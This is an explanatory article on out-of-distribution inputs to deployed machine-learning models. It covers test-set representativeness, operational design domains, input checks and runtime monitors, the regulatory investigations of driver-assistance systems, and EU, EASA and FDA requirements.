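# Out-of-distribution inputs to deployed models: keeping them out, or specifying what the model should do with them

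## What a model test covers, and how an input can fall outside it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before deployment, its developers run it on examples with known answers and count the mistakes. The error rate holds for inputs like those in the test. In use, the model will also receive other inputs, such as a tissue slide from an unfamiliar scanner, a road sign from a country where nobody collected data, or a question in a language the developers never tried. A distribution is the range of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution behind the model's training and test data.

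Most models still produce an answer when they receive out-of-distribution inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Unless something stops it, the classifier labels the user's face as some kind of food. Developers can try to keep such inputs away from the model, or they can decide in advance how the model should handle them. Both approaches require developers to define which inputs the tests cover, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

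### The test set and the population behind it

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. An algorithm fits the model to the training set by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. Developers use the tuning set to choose settings that the algorithm does not adjust. They keep the test set out of development and use it to measure the finished model. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, describe this division for health screening. They warn against trying many versions of a model on one test set and keeping the one that scores best, because its score is then partly luck.

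Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) say in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* that training data should yield the best possible model, while test data should yield the most realistic estimate of how that model will perform in routine work. A developer may therefore add artificially altered images to a training set. Using them in place of real images in a test set makes the estimate unreliable, because the software that produces them relies on simplified assumptions about how real slides vary.

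Homeyer and colleagues base their definition of "realistic" on the model's intended use, meaning the diagnostic task it serves and the kind of image it is used on. All the images the model may be given in that use make up its target population, and the test set must be an adequate sample of them. Tissue images vary with the patient's age, ethnicity and stage of disease. They also vary because laboratories cut sections thicker or thinner and stain them darker or lighter, slides carry folds, air bubbles, fingerprints and pen marks, and scanners differ in focus and resolution. A representative sample includes this variety in roughly the proportions in which it occurs. One way to obtain such a sample, according to Homeyer and colleagues, is to collect every case that passes through several laboratories in different countries over a period such as a year.

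Selection can easily bias a test sample. If a researcher picks only clear cancers and clearly healthy tissue, the borderline cases go missing and the measured accuracy comes out too high, which Chalkidou and colleagues call spectrum bias. A curator who removes poor-quality slides makes a similar mistake if the model will have to read such slides in practice. But if the laboratory removes them before the model runs, they belong outside the test set, so Homeyer and colleagues want test images collected at the point in the workflow where the model will run. The test result therefore depends on the quality control upstream. A hospital that runs the same model without that control is using it on a different population of images, even with the same patients and scanner.

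Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, apply the same idea to a component that recognises traffic signs on German roads. A learned component has examples in place of the specification that states what ordinary software must do, so nobody has written down the right answer for a picture outside the dataset. Its requirements are therefore statistical, such as an accuracy of at least 95%, with 99.9% confidence that the true figure is no lower. Jöckel and colleagues call the context and conditions in which the component is meant to work its "target application scope", and they want the test set to represent it.

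The 99.9% confidence comes from a short calculation. If the true accuracy were below 95%, the chance of the model classifying 135 randomly drawn images all correctly would be less than 0.95^135, which is just under one in a thousand. So a test of 135 images with no errors is enough to support the claim. The calculation assumes only that the images are drawn at random from the population, and it uses nothing about signs, cameras or neural networks. It therefore provides no evidence, favourable or unfavourable, about an image that could not have been drawn. Jöckel and colleagues point out that situations outside the population are also often difficult to detect.

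### How outside inputs change the error rate

Write e_in for the error rate on the target population, which the test estimates. Write q for the share of inputs in deployment that come from outside it, and e_out for the error rate on those. An input comes from inside with probability 1 − q and from outside with probability q, so the error rate that users experience is the weighted average

deployed error = (1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out

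Suppose a model has a tested error of 2%, but 5% of the inputs it receives in deployment come from outside the tested population, and it gets 60% of those wrong. The inside inputs contribute 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% and the outside inputs contribute 0.05 × 60% = 3.0%, so the deployed error is 4.9%, more than twice the tested error. The outside inputs account for about 61% of all the mistakes. If the model got every outside input wrong, the total would be 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%, the worst case for this share of outside inputs. This happens when the outside inputs belong to a category for which the model has no label, because any label it gives them is wrong.

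A larger test does not fix this. With 10,000 test images and a measured error of 2%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.27 percentage points to either side. A million images would shrink that to about 0.03 points, but the outside inputs would still add 2.9 points of error that the test does not measure, because the test set contains none of them.

The formula is hard to use because testers know only one of its three numbers. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) adds q, the probability of use outside the scope, to the tested failure rate of a German stop-sign detector. Such use may occur because the vehicle crosses into France or because Germany changes the design of its signs. The paper estimates q from fleet records of where vehicles went and what their cameras recorded, and from how often signs changed in the past. It lets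 q grow with the time since the test. A theoretical paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), takes the much more pessimistic view that nobody can obtain any information about the share of OOD data, because those data are unavailable at the time of learning.

The two positions disagree less than they appear to. The theoretical result applies to someone who has only the training sample, whereas fleet records provide further evidence. But the records show only the departures that somebody thought to look for, such as a border crossing. They are a poor guide to kinds of input that have not yet appeared.

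The error e_out is an average over very different cases, so any single number for it rests on a guess about which outside inputs will occur. A car tested on German stop signs may lose little accuracy on French ones, because they look much alike. If a sign is redesigned, the error on that sign could rise towards 100%.

Even e_in changes if the mix of cases inside the population changes. Homeyer and colleagues describe models that do well on average but much worse on certain subsets, a pattern known as hidden stratification, with differences that can exceed 20%. Suppose a model errs on 1.4% of common cases and on 21.4% of a rare subtype that makes up 3% of the population, for an average of 2.0%. At a specialist hospital where that subtype makes up 30% of cases, the error rate will be 7.4%, even though any one of the hospital's slides could have been in the test set. For this reason Homeyer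 and colleagues want separate results for each relevant subset, with enough images in each to make the results meaningful.

### Conditions, data and correct answers

So far, "outside" has meant outside the target population. Engineers and researchers draw at least three different boundaries, and treating them as one causes much of the confusion in the field.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written list of the conditions under which people have decided a system should work, such as place, weather, time of day or equipment. The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. Unlike the target population, an ODD doesn't include how often each condition occurs. For example, if the ODD is "German roads in daylight", the target population is the pictures that cars' cameras deliver under those conditions,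 in the proportions in which they occur.

An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that produced the training and test data. The boundary of that distribution depends on which data the developers collected. In a good project the data cover the ODD, but this isn't guaranteed.

A model's scope is the set of inputs on which that model is correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope of f contains every x for which f(x) = Ω(x). Retraining the model or replacing it with another design changes the scope but not the ODD or the data.

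*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws these relations as nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. Inside it is C, the ODD, and inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the model has captured. M has holes, marked B, where the model fails because of its structure or training. An input can therefore go wrong in three places: outside C, where no one has claimed the system will work; in C but outside M, usually because there was too little data; or in B. For a car with full autonomy on any road, C equals W, so a failure can't be attributed to an input outside the ODD.

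Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use overlapping sets instead. The ODD is the largest. The in-distribution domain and the model scope both lie inside it and partly overlap. The drawing gives names to the ways in which the sets come apart:

- An ODD violation is an input from outside the stated conditions.
- An OOD threat is an input that the ODD admits and the data do not cover.
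- An in-distribution error is a familiar input that the model gets wrong.
- Generalisation is a correct answer to an OOD input.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to place the in-distribution domain wholly inside the ODD, because this reflects how developers ought to collect data. But when they checked the 12,212 training images for a runway detector against its ODD, only about 64% lay inside.

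Hodge and colleagues count the holes in their diagram (region B) as OOD with respect to the model, even though the data may well have included such inputs. Dario and colleagues classify a familiar input that the model gets wrong as in-distribution but outside the model scope. The second usage is cleaner because it separates an input's origin from whether the model got it right.

### Shifts, new classes and anomalies

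Inputs can fall outside the distribution in different ways, and how they do so determines whether a right answer exists. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for each input, given by p(y|x), stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Hodge and colleagues list several more mundane causes: a camera mounting that works loose, a software module that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius, and a car built for American roads and imported into Britain.

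Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs contain. Typically, the input belongs to a novel class, one for which the model has no correct label, such as a frog shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Better training on the existing labels can't help in this case, and the model should not answer with any of them. Other cases are less clear. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) asks whether a sketch of a dog, or a breed absent from the training set, counts as OOD for a classifier that has learned "dog". The answer depends on what the label was supposed to mean, which can't be determined from the training images alone.

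Hodge and colleagues also count concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change, as semantic. If pathologists redrew the line between two tumour grades, the correct grade for some slides would change, and no one could detect this by inspecting the slides.

An anomaly is a single input that differs markedly from most of the data, such as a corrupted image file. Anomalies can occur without any shift. A laboratory may always have torn one tissue section in a thousand, and these anomalies belong to the target population if the model is supposed to cope with them. A shift affects a whole stream of inputs, each of which may look unremarkable. Yang and colleagues distinguish five research fields that address these related problems, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and OOD detection. The fields differ partly in how they treat unusual inputs, which are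 usually seen as defects or fraud in anomaly detection but as something to learn from in novelty detection.

### Hard cases

Applied to particular inputs, the definitions often give different verdicts.

| Input | Inside the ODD? | In-distribution? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese traffic sign, European system | No | No | Usually not |
| Rare European sign, absent from the training set | Yes | Depends on how the data were collected | Probably not |
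| Slightly blurred tissue slide | Depends on where the developer drew the line | Depends on the slides collected | Often |
| Brightened photograph, answered correctly | Depends on the stated lighting conditions | No, if the data held only normal exposures | Yes |
| Ordinary photograph, answered wrongly | Yes | Yes | No |

Hodge and colleagues give the Chinese sign as an example of an input outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. Many Chinese signs would be novel classes for such a car. But China's stop sign is also a red octagon, with a Chinese character where the European one has a word, and a European system might well read it correctly. Even then, it would be an ODD violation, because the makers did not undertake to handle Chinese signs.

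Hodge and colleagues place a rare European sign, one with only a few training images, in the part of the ODD that the model fails to cover. If a sign has no training images at all, whether it is OOD depends on how the images were collected. If the survey vehicles drove everywhere and never passed one, the sign belongs to the distribution and chance left it out of the sample; a sign that appears once in 100,000 pictures is more likely than not to be missing from a set of 50,000. If the vehicles drove only on motorways and the sign stands only in villages, it is OOD. Someone who has only the dataset can't tell these two cases apart, and the model will probably do equally badly in both because it lacks the same examples.

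Homeyer and colleagues prepared series of slide images in which blur, or foreign objects on the slide, gradually get worse. The images at one end clearly belong to the intended use and those at the other end clearly do not, but it is not obvious where to draw the line between them. They recommend collecting examples from both sides so that people sort slides consistently, which makes the boundary usable even though it is still a convention.

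Guérin and colleagues measured accuracy on a similar series of images. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, step by step and ran a common neural network on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the next three levels. No jump in this series marks the edge of the distribution. Even at the mildest level the images look different from the training data, but the model still classifies most of them correctly, so a check that rejected them all as OOD would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

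The opposite case, a wrong answer on an ordinary input, also occurred in the same experiment. The network misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered test images and 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Some inputs therefore fall outside the model's scope even though they are training images, which are as in-distribution as an input can be.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a flawless OOD detector would help. Because they knew which dataset each image came from, they could simulate one that rejected every OOD image and accepted all others. They tested it with 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. Even with novel classes, where every OOD image is an error by definition, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It caught a smaller share with covariate shift and with adversarial attacks (images altered on purpose to fool a network).

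That percentage depends heavily on how many OOD images the experimenters mix in. In the worked example above, where 5% of inputs come from outside, a flawless OOD detector would catch the 3.0 errors per hundred inputs that come from outside and miss the 1.9 that come from inside, or 39% of all errors. When outside inputs are rare and the model is mediocre, most errors occur on inputs inside the distribution.

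### Whether "out-of-distribution" is the right name

Results like these have led some researchers to criticize the term itself. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls it a misnomer. In his example, an aircraft camera photographs a runway with an eagle in the corner of the picture. No training picture contained an eagle, so strictly the new one could not have come from the training distribution, but everybody still expects the model to work out the aircraft's position. Valentin argues that nobody can define in terms of pixels when a picture is close enough to the training pictures without a great deal of human judgement or very extensive data.

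He thinks a broader reference distribution does not make the term useful either. If the picture is compared with all feasible runway pictures in clear weather between 300 and 3,000 feet, someone can always add another condition, and no rule determines when the description is complete. Even a perfect description would reveal little about how the model performs, because any finite training set covers only part of the distribution described. Guérin and colleagues cite other researchers' mathematical finding that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, a new image almost never lies between the training images. Ordinary test images therefore also require the model to extrapolate, and only the training data are indisputably in-distribution.

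Valentin proposes defining OOD by how a model would perform if it were trained many times, with different random starting points, slightly different designs or different subsamples of the data. An input is in-distribution if it has a true answer, the retrained models give nearly the same prediction for it, and their uncertainty estimates on it are reliable. Every other input is OOD. The eagle picture is therefore in-distribution as long as the retrained models still give nearly the same position for the aircraft, with reliable uncertainty estimates.

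Guérin and colleagues would rather set the notion aside and evaluate any monitor by model scope, meaning by the errors it catches. As a compromise, they suggest calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is fixed, but it cannot classify a single image. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses a similar definition for closed commercial models, because their makers do not release the training data and outsiders cannot compare an input with it. The benchmark instead treats a drop in performance, confirmed by a statistical test, as evidence that the images are OOD. However, a set of familiar but difficult images would also produce a drop.

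*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark for detection methods, instead defines an input as OOD if its probability density under the reference distribution is vanishingly small. It treats this definition as agreeing with an earlier description of OOD inputs as "test samples to which the model cannot generalize". It argues that such an improbable input is ill-posed for a model trained on the reference distribution, so the model certainly cannot make a prediction for it. This argument is convincing for a novel class but much less so for the brightened photographs, most of which the network still got right.

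Defenders of a data-based definition have a practical point. Model scope is defined by correct answers, which nobody has when the model is in operation. Dario and colleagues concede that the notion is purely theoretical for this reason. Scope also includes inputs that the model gets right by luck. A classifier with two possible answers will be right about half the time on pictures so degraded that it is only guessing, and each correct guess puts a picture inside its scope. Valentin's definition deals with luck, because retrained models would not all guess alike. But he points out that simple models of the same type can agree closely far from their data and all be wrong, so agreement alone does not show that an input is safe.

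Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, also find the standard definition inadequate, but they respond by dividing OOD data into four kinds. They worry that a researcher who makes progress on one kind may believe, and lead others to believe, that the progress applies to all four.

The performance camp seems right that what matters in the end is whether the model's answer is wrong. But the older notion, based on where an input came from, is still useful because developers can apply it before they have trained a model, and to each new input without knowing its true answer. It is sensible to use "out-of-distribution" for an input's origin and "outside the model scope" for a wrong answer, and to treat the first as imperfect evidence of the second.

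### Two responses

A developer who expects inputs from beyond the test can respond in two ways, and one system can use both. The first is to stop those inputs before anybody uses the model's output. An input check, meaning any rule, procedure or detector that decides whether an input may go to the model, can reject them at the start. A monitor, meaning a component that watches the model's inputs, internal values or outputs in operation, can reject a case later. Rejecting these inputs lowers q among the inputs that receive an answer. The second way is to write a behaviour specification, which states before deployment what outputs or actions are acceptable for a described set of inputs, including inputs that nobody could sample. For example, it might require that a pathology model never report "no tumour" for an image without tissue in it. The developers then build that behaviour into the model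 and check it, which lowers e_out, where "error" now means a breach of the specification.

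## Stating which inputs are allowed and blocking the others

The most direct way to keep unsuitable inputs from a model is to specify which inputs it may receive and block the rest with ordinary rules. This requires no second model, and an engineer can read a rule to see why it rejected an input. How well this works depends on whether the specification captures what makes an input suitable and whether anything makes users follow it.

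### Writing the boundary down

Developers usually define the allowed inputs across several documents, which get more specific the closer they are to the software. The most general is the intended-use statement, such as "detecting diabetic eye disease in adults from photographs of the retina". Homeyer and colleagues want developers to settle this statement, including which artefacts and scanner types it allows, before they collect test data. Otherwise, a developer who has already seen the results could limit the allowed inputs to images that the model happens to get right.

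An operational design domain (ODD) also specifies the operating conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into parameters with permitted ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and the relations between those parameters. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. Some ranges are fairly obvious, but the paper describes many of the relations as almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather.

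In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) show how to turn a vague idea of "good conditions" into numbers, using a self-parking car as the example. They first list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and what each ability depends on. They then trace a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view, back through a fault tree, which is a diagram of the events that can combine to cause it. The events at the bottom of the tree point to measurable conditions, and they give these units and limits. For example, moderate rain is 0.25 to 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest of five grades of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

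An acquisition protocol specifies how an input must be produced, including the equipment, its settings and the preparation of the patient or specimen. A data schema lists the fields that accompany each input, with their types and allowed values, in a form that software can check directly, unlike a paragraph of prose. But this check doesn't cover any part of the intended use that has no field in the schema.

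### Kinds of barrier

Instructions to users are the weakest barrier, because they work only if users read, remember and follow them. But they can cover conditions that no device measures, such as whether a patient has had eye surgery.

Manufacturers can also restrict equipment and location. A company can sell its software only with a specific camera, or a vehicle can check its satellite position against a map of permitted roads. These restrictions remove variation between cameras or locations without analyzing the input itself. They don't help when permitted equipment deteriorates, because a camera with a scratched lens still meets the requirement.

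Range and format checks cover file type, image dimensions, colour channels and numerical fields. They catch some faults and miss others of the same kind. For example, Hodge and colleagues list confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius as a fault. A rule that allows air temperatures up to 50 °C would block a reading of 72 °F that the software takes for 72 °C, but would let through 40 °F taken for 40 °C.

Image-quality checks calculate a number from the pixels. A common measure of focus compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours. In a row of brightness values that crosses a sharp edge, such as 10, 10, 90, 90, the second and third values each differ from the average of their two neighbours by 40. If blur turns the row into 10, 37, 63, 90, both differences shrink to 0.5. A program can calculate these differences over the whole image and reject the image if they vary too little. Homeyer and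 colleagues describe tools that use sharpness, brightness and predominant colours, or that look for particular defects such as folds and air bubbles. In 2022 they judged that none of these tools was mature enough to sort test images without human supervision.

A system can also apply rules to sensors that the model does not use. A light meter, for example, still detects darkness when the camera picture is too poor to interpret. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed live measurements of the surroundings into a probabilistic network that estimates how likely a parking car's object detector is to work correctly at that moment, with a margin of uncertainty.

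### Three photographs of the retina

Suppose a company builds a classifier that labels photographs of the retina "healthy" or "diabetic retinopathy" (damage that diabetes does to the eye's blood vessels). The company has tested the classifier on photographs of adults taken with two camera models. It writes a schema with four rules, and the software applies them to every photograph before the classifier runs.

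| Field | Rule | First photograph | Second photograph | Third photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Model A or B | A | A | B |
| Resolution | At least 1,600 × 1,600 pixels | 2,000 × 2,000 | 2,000 × 2,000 | 1,800 × 1,800 |
| Patient's age | 18 or over | 58 | 61 | 47 |
| Focus score | At least 100 | 240 | 45 | 210 |
| Decision | All four rules met | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Suitable for the classifier? | | Yes | No, too blurred | No, different disease |

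The software reads the camera and resolution from the file, takes the age from the patient's record and calculates the focus score from the pixels. The first photograph meets all four rules and goes to the classifier. The second fails the focus rule, so the software prompts the operator to retake it.

The third photograph is sharp and comes from a permitted camera and an adult patient. The patient does not have diabetic retinopathy, but a blocked vein in the retina has caused bleeding. Both of the classifier's labels are wrong, so this is a semantic shift. The four rules don't block it because they cover only how the photograph was taken and whose eye it shows, not which disease the eye has.

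The company could add a field for other eye diseases. That would help with patients who already have a diagnosis, but many patients come to a screening programme because nobody has examined their eyes. For these patients, someone would have to examine them first to fill in the field correctly.

The rules are still worth having. In the earlier worked example, 5% of inputs came from outside the tested population, and the deployed error was 4.9%. Suppose the rules stop four of every five outside inputs and reject nothing else. Of every 100 inputs, 96 then reach the model, which makes on average 1.9 errors on the 95 inside inputs and 0.6 on the one outside input, an error rate of 2.6%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes the model does no worse on the outside inputs that get through than it would have done on those the rules stop.

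### Telling drivers about the boundary, or enforcing it

Makers of driver-assistance systems can tell drivers not to switch the system on outside its operational design domain (ODD), or they can prevent drivers from doing so. Similarly, a label inside a fuel flap tells drivers to use petrol, while a filler neck too narrow for a diesel nozzle stops them from putting in diesel.

With partial automation such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In response, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended in 2017 that manufacturers build in a safeguard that prevents use outside the conditions the system was designed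 for, known as its operational design domain (ODD). It also asked federal agencies to verify that manufacturers had done this, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. In 2020 the board asked for an evaluation of whether Autopilot's ability to operate outside its ODD posed an unreasonable risk (CollisionWeek, 2020). It again asked for better oversight of such systems in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

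One can reasonably argue that drivers should make the decision, because they remain responsible for the car and can see conditions that no map contains. The NTSB counters that people monitor automation poorly and that drivers can stop paying attention for long periods. If so, drivers become less reliable at enforcing the boundary the longer the system runs without trouble.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after a long investigation by the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that investigators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and delivered the remedy as a software update. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation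 after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla also said it disagreed with the agency's findings.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of this remedy. Drivers could still engage Autopilot off the highway, but the car now required more attention from them when it approached traffic controls there. The other parts were larger warnings, closer monitoring just after engagement, a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly had to cut off, and an optional simpler way of switching Autopilot on, intended to reduce confusion about which functions were active. Tesla therefore supervised drivers more strictly but still relied on them to use Autopilot only where it was meant to be used.

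NHTSA doubted that this was enough, and in April 2024 it opened an inquiry into the remedy. It had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The optional part of the remedy was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who switched it on could switch it off again while driving. The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because we would also need to know how many crashes it prevented. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would allow a comparison.

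By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a notice closing its inquiry into the remedy. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation of the system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA lists nine crashes, one fatal, in which the system may have failed to detect that poor visibility was degrading its performance and to warn the driver appropriately. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, and that Tesla had told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. The investigation was still under way in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*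 (2026).

Enforcing a visibility limit requires a way to measure visibility. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so they must judge visibility from the same images they use to drive, which fog and glare degrade. An independent sensor would make the limit easier to enforce, at extra cost.

Ford restricts its hands-free system, BlueCruise, to stretches of highway that it has approved and mapped. This enforces the location part of an ODD, but a road can change after Ford has mapped it. Carrier Management (2026) reported a crash in Philadelphia in which a Ford travelling at 72 mph, where construction had lowered the speed limit to 45, struck a stationary car and two people died. After investigating this crash and one in San Antonio, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can do. It also asked Ford to limit how far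 above the speed limit drivers can set the system.

Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that Congress could change how NHTSA evaluates automated vehicles, keep the status quo, or reduce federal requirements. Nine years after first asking for a built-in safeguard, the NTSB is still asking for federal guidelines.

### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts normally write the ODD early in a project, before there is much data. Christensen and colleagues propose a method for deriving it afterwards from recorded operating conditions. Each record is a point x with one number per parameter, such as speed, altitude or distance to another aircraft. The method assigns every possible point an affinity between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly the data support including it. It works as follows:

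1. Engineers label each record as inside or outside the ODD. They set some inside records aside for calibration and merge records that are identical at the recording equipment's resolution, so that an aircraft that spends an hour in one state does not count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.
2. Each remaining inside record xᵢ becomes an anchor, and the method places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around it: αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)). The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ determines how quickly it falls along each parameter.
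3. The method sets these widths from the gaps between neighbouring anchors. With N anchors, the greatest width is √(ln N) times the median gap, or about 2.6 gaps for 1,000 anchors. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels, so a single unusual record does not open up a large region.
4. It combines the kernels into one affinity, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at some point, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
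5. It calculates the affinity at every record labelled outside. If any exceeds a chosen cap, the method shrinks the kernel that contributes most there and repeats this until none does.
6. It uses the records set aside in the first step to choose a threshold such that new inside records fall below it with at most a chosen probability, say 10%. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches the threshold.

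The method assumes that the labels are correct and that the parameters are independent of each other near each anchor, although they can depend on each other over longer distances. The 10% guarantee in the last step holds only if conditions after deployment are statistically similar to the calibration records.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew, and compared it with drawing the tightest convex boundary around all the data, which also encloses any gaps inside. They measured the overlap between the derived and true regions as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. For an ODD in two separate pieces, the overlap was 0.855 with kernels and 0.488 with the convex boundary. For a banana shape it was 0.775 and 0.338, and for a ring the two methods scored about the same. Established statistical methods for the same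 task did about as well as the kernels, so the main advantage of the kernel method is that its result is reproducible and doesn't depend on the order of the data, which matters to a certifier. The method was much less stable with sparse data in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the default kernel widths gave an overlap of at most 0.029, compared with up to 0.591 for narrower kernels.

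The second test used research versions of the vertical (622,110 anchors) and horizontal (385,925 anchors) parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At the threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid records, more than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted region, and the method cannot distinguish unrecorded conditions from forbidden ones.

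The opposite error, including unsafe conditions in the derived ODD, is more dangerous. It happens when operators have regularly used a system in unsafe conditions and recorded the results, unless somebody labels those conditions as outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. It seems most useful for checking an expert's ODD, since each disagreement between the two comes from either a gap in the data or a mistake in the expert's ODD.

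### What regulators require

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions stating the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. Article 15 requires the systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in themselves or their environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Neither article explicitly requires a system to refuse an input outside the limits stated in the instructions.

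These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which in the original Act include medical devices. The two articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

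EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation covers the boundary in more detail. EASA asks applicants to define the ODD of the learned component through parameters and to trace these to the conditions in which the whole system operates. It also asks for the system to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the performance holds, and to tell users when they do not. This guidance is not legally binding. Christensen and colleagues also cite a proposed new issue from June 2026, which extends to safety-related AI more generally.

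*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs, users and environment, name compatible input devices and acquisition protocols in the labelling, and plan how to monitor performance after the sale. These recommendations are not binding, but a separate FDA regulation for retinal diagnostic software requires manufacturers to offer training in taking good images and to warn users about factors that affect image quality. The company in the retinal example could meet these requirements with a manual and a course, without building a focus check.

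### Where explicit rules run out

Engineers state an ODD for the whole system, but the model receives only an image. Half a centimetre of rain per hour looks very different at noon, under headlights or through a wet windscreen, so a car inside its ODD can still produce OOD images. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies and found that they struggled to connect requirements for the whole system to requirements for the images. One could work out roughly what accuracy a driving function needed, but not how precisely people had to label the training images to achieve it. Another asked what it would mean to have covered child pedestrians, which could depend on the child's size in the picture, the surroundings or the variety of children. The practitioners also said that detecting when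 a car leaves its ODD is a challenge.

Rules that software learns from data can fail in less obvious ways, such as by contradicting each other. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated runs of their parking car to refine its limits automatically. One of the resulting rules puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same lighting and fog, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it as long as rain stays below 1.84 cm per hour. In those conditions, a car doing 60 km/h in light rain is both inside and outside the ODD. An engineer still has to check for such contradictions, but they are easier to notice in short rules like these than in a neural network.

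A fixed limit also imposes a sharp cutoff on suitability, which changes gradually. In the retinal example, the software accepts a photograph with a focus score of 101 and rejects one with 99, although no doctor could tell them apart. Raising the limit removes more bad photographs but also more usable ones, as clinics in Thailand found when a retinal system rejected many of theirs. Christensen and colleagues suggest basing graded warnings on their affinity measure, so that an operator learns that conditions are deteriorating before the system crosses the boundary. Such warnings help in a cockpit, but a laboratory that processes one slide at a time still has to decide whether to use each slide.

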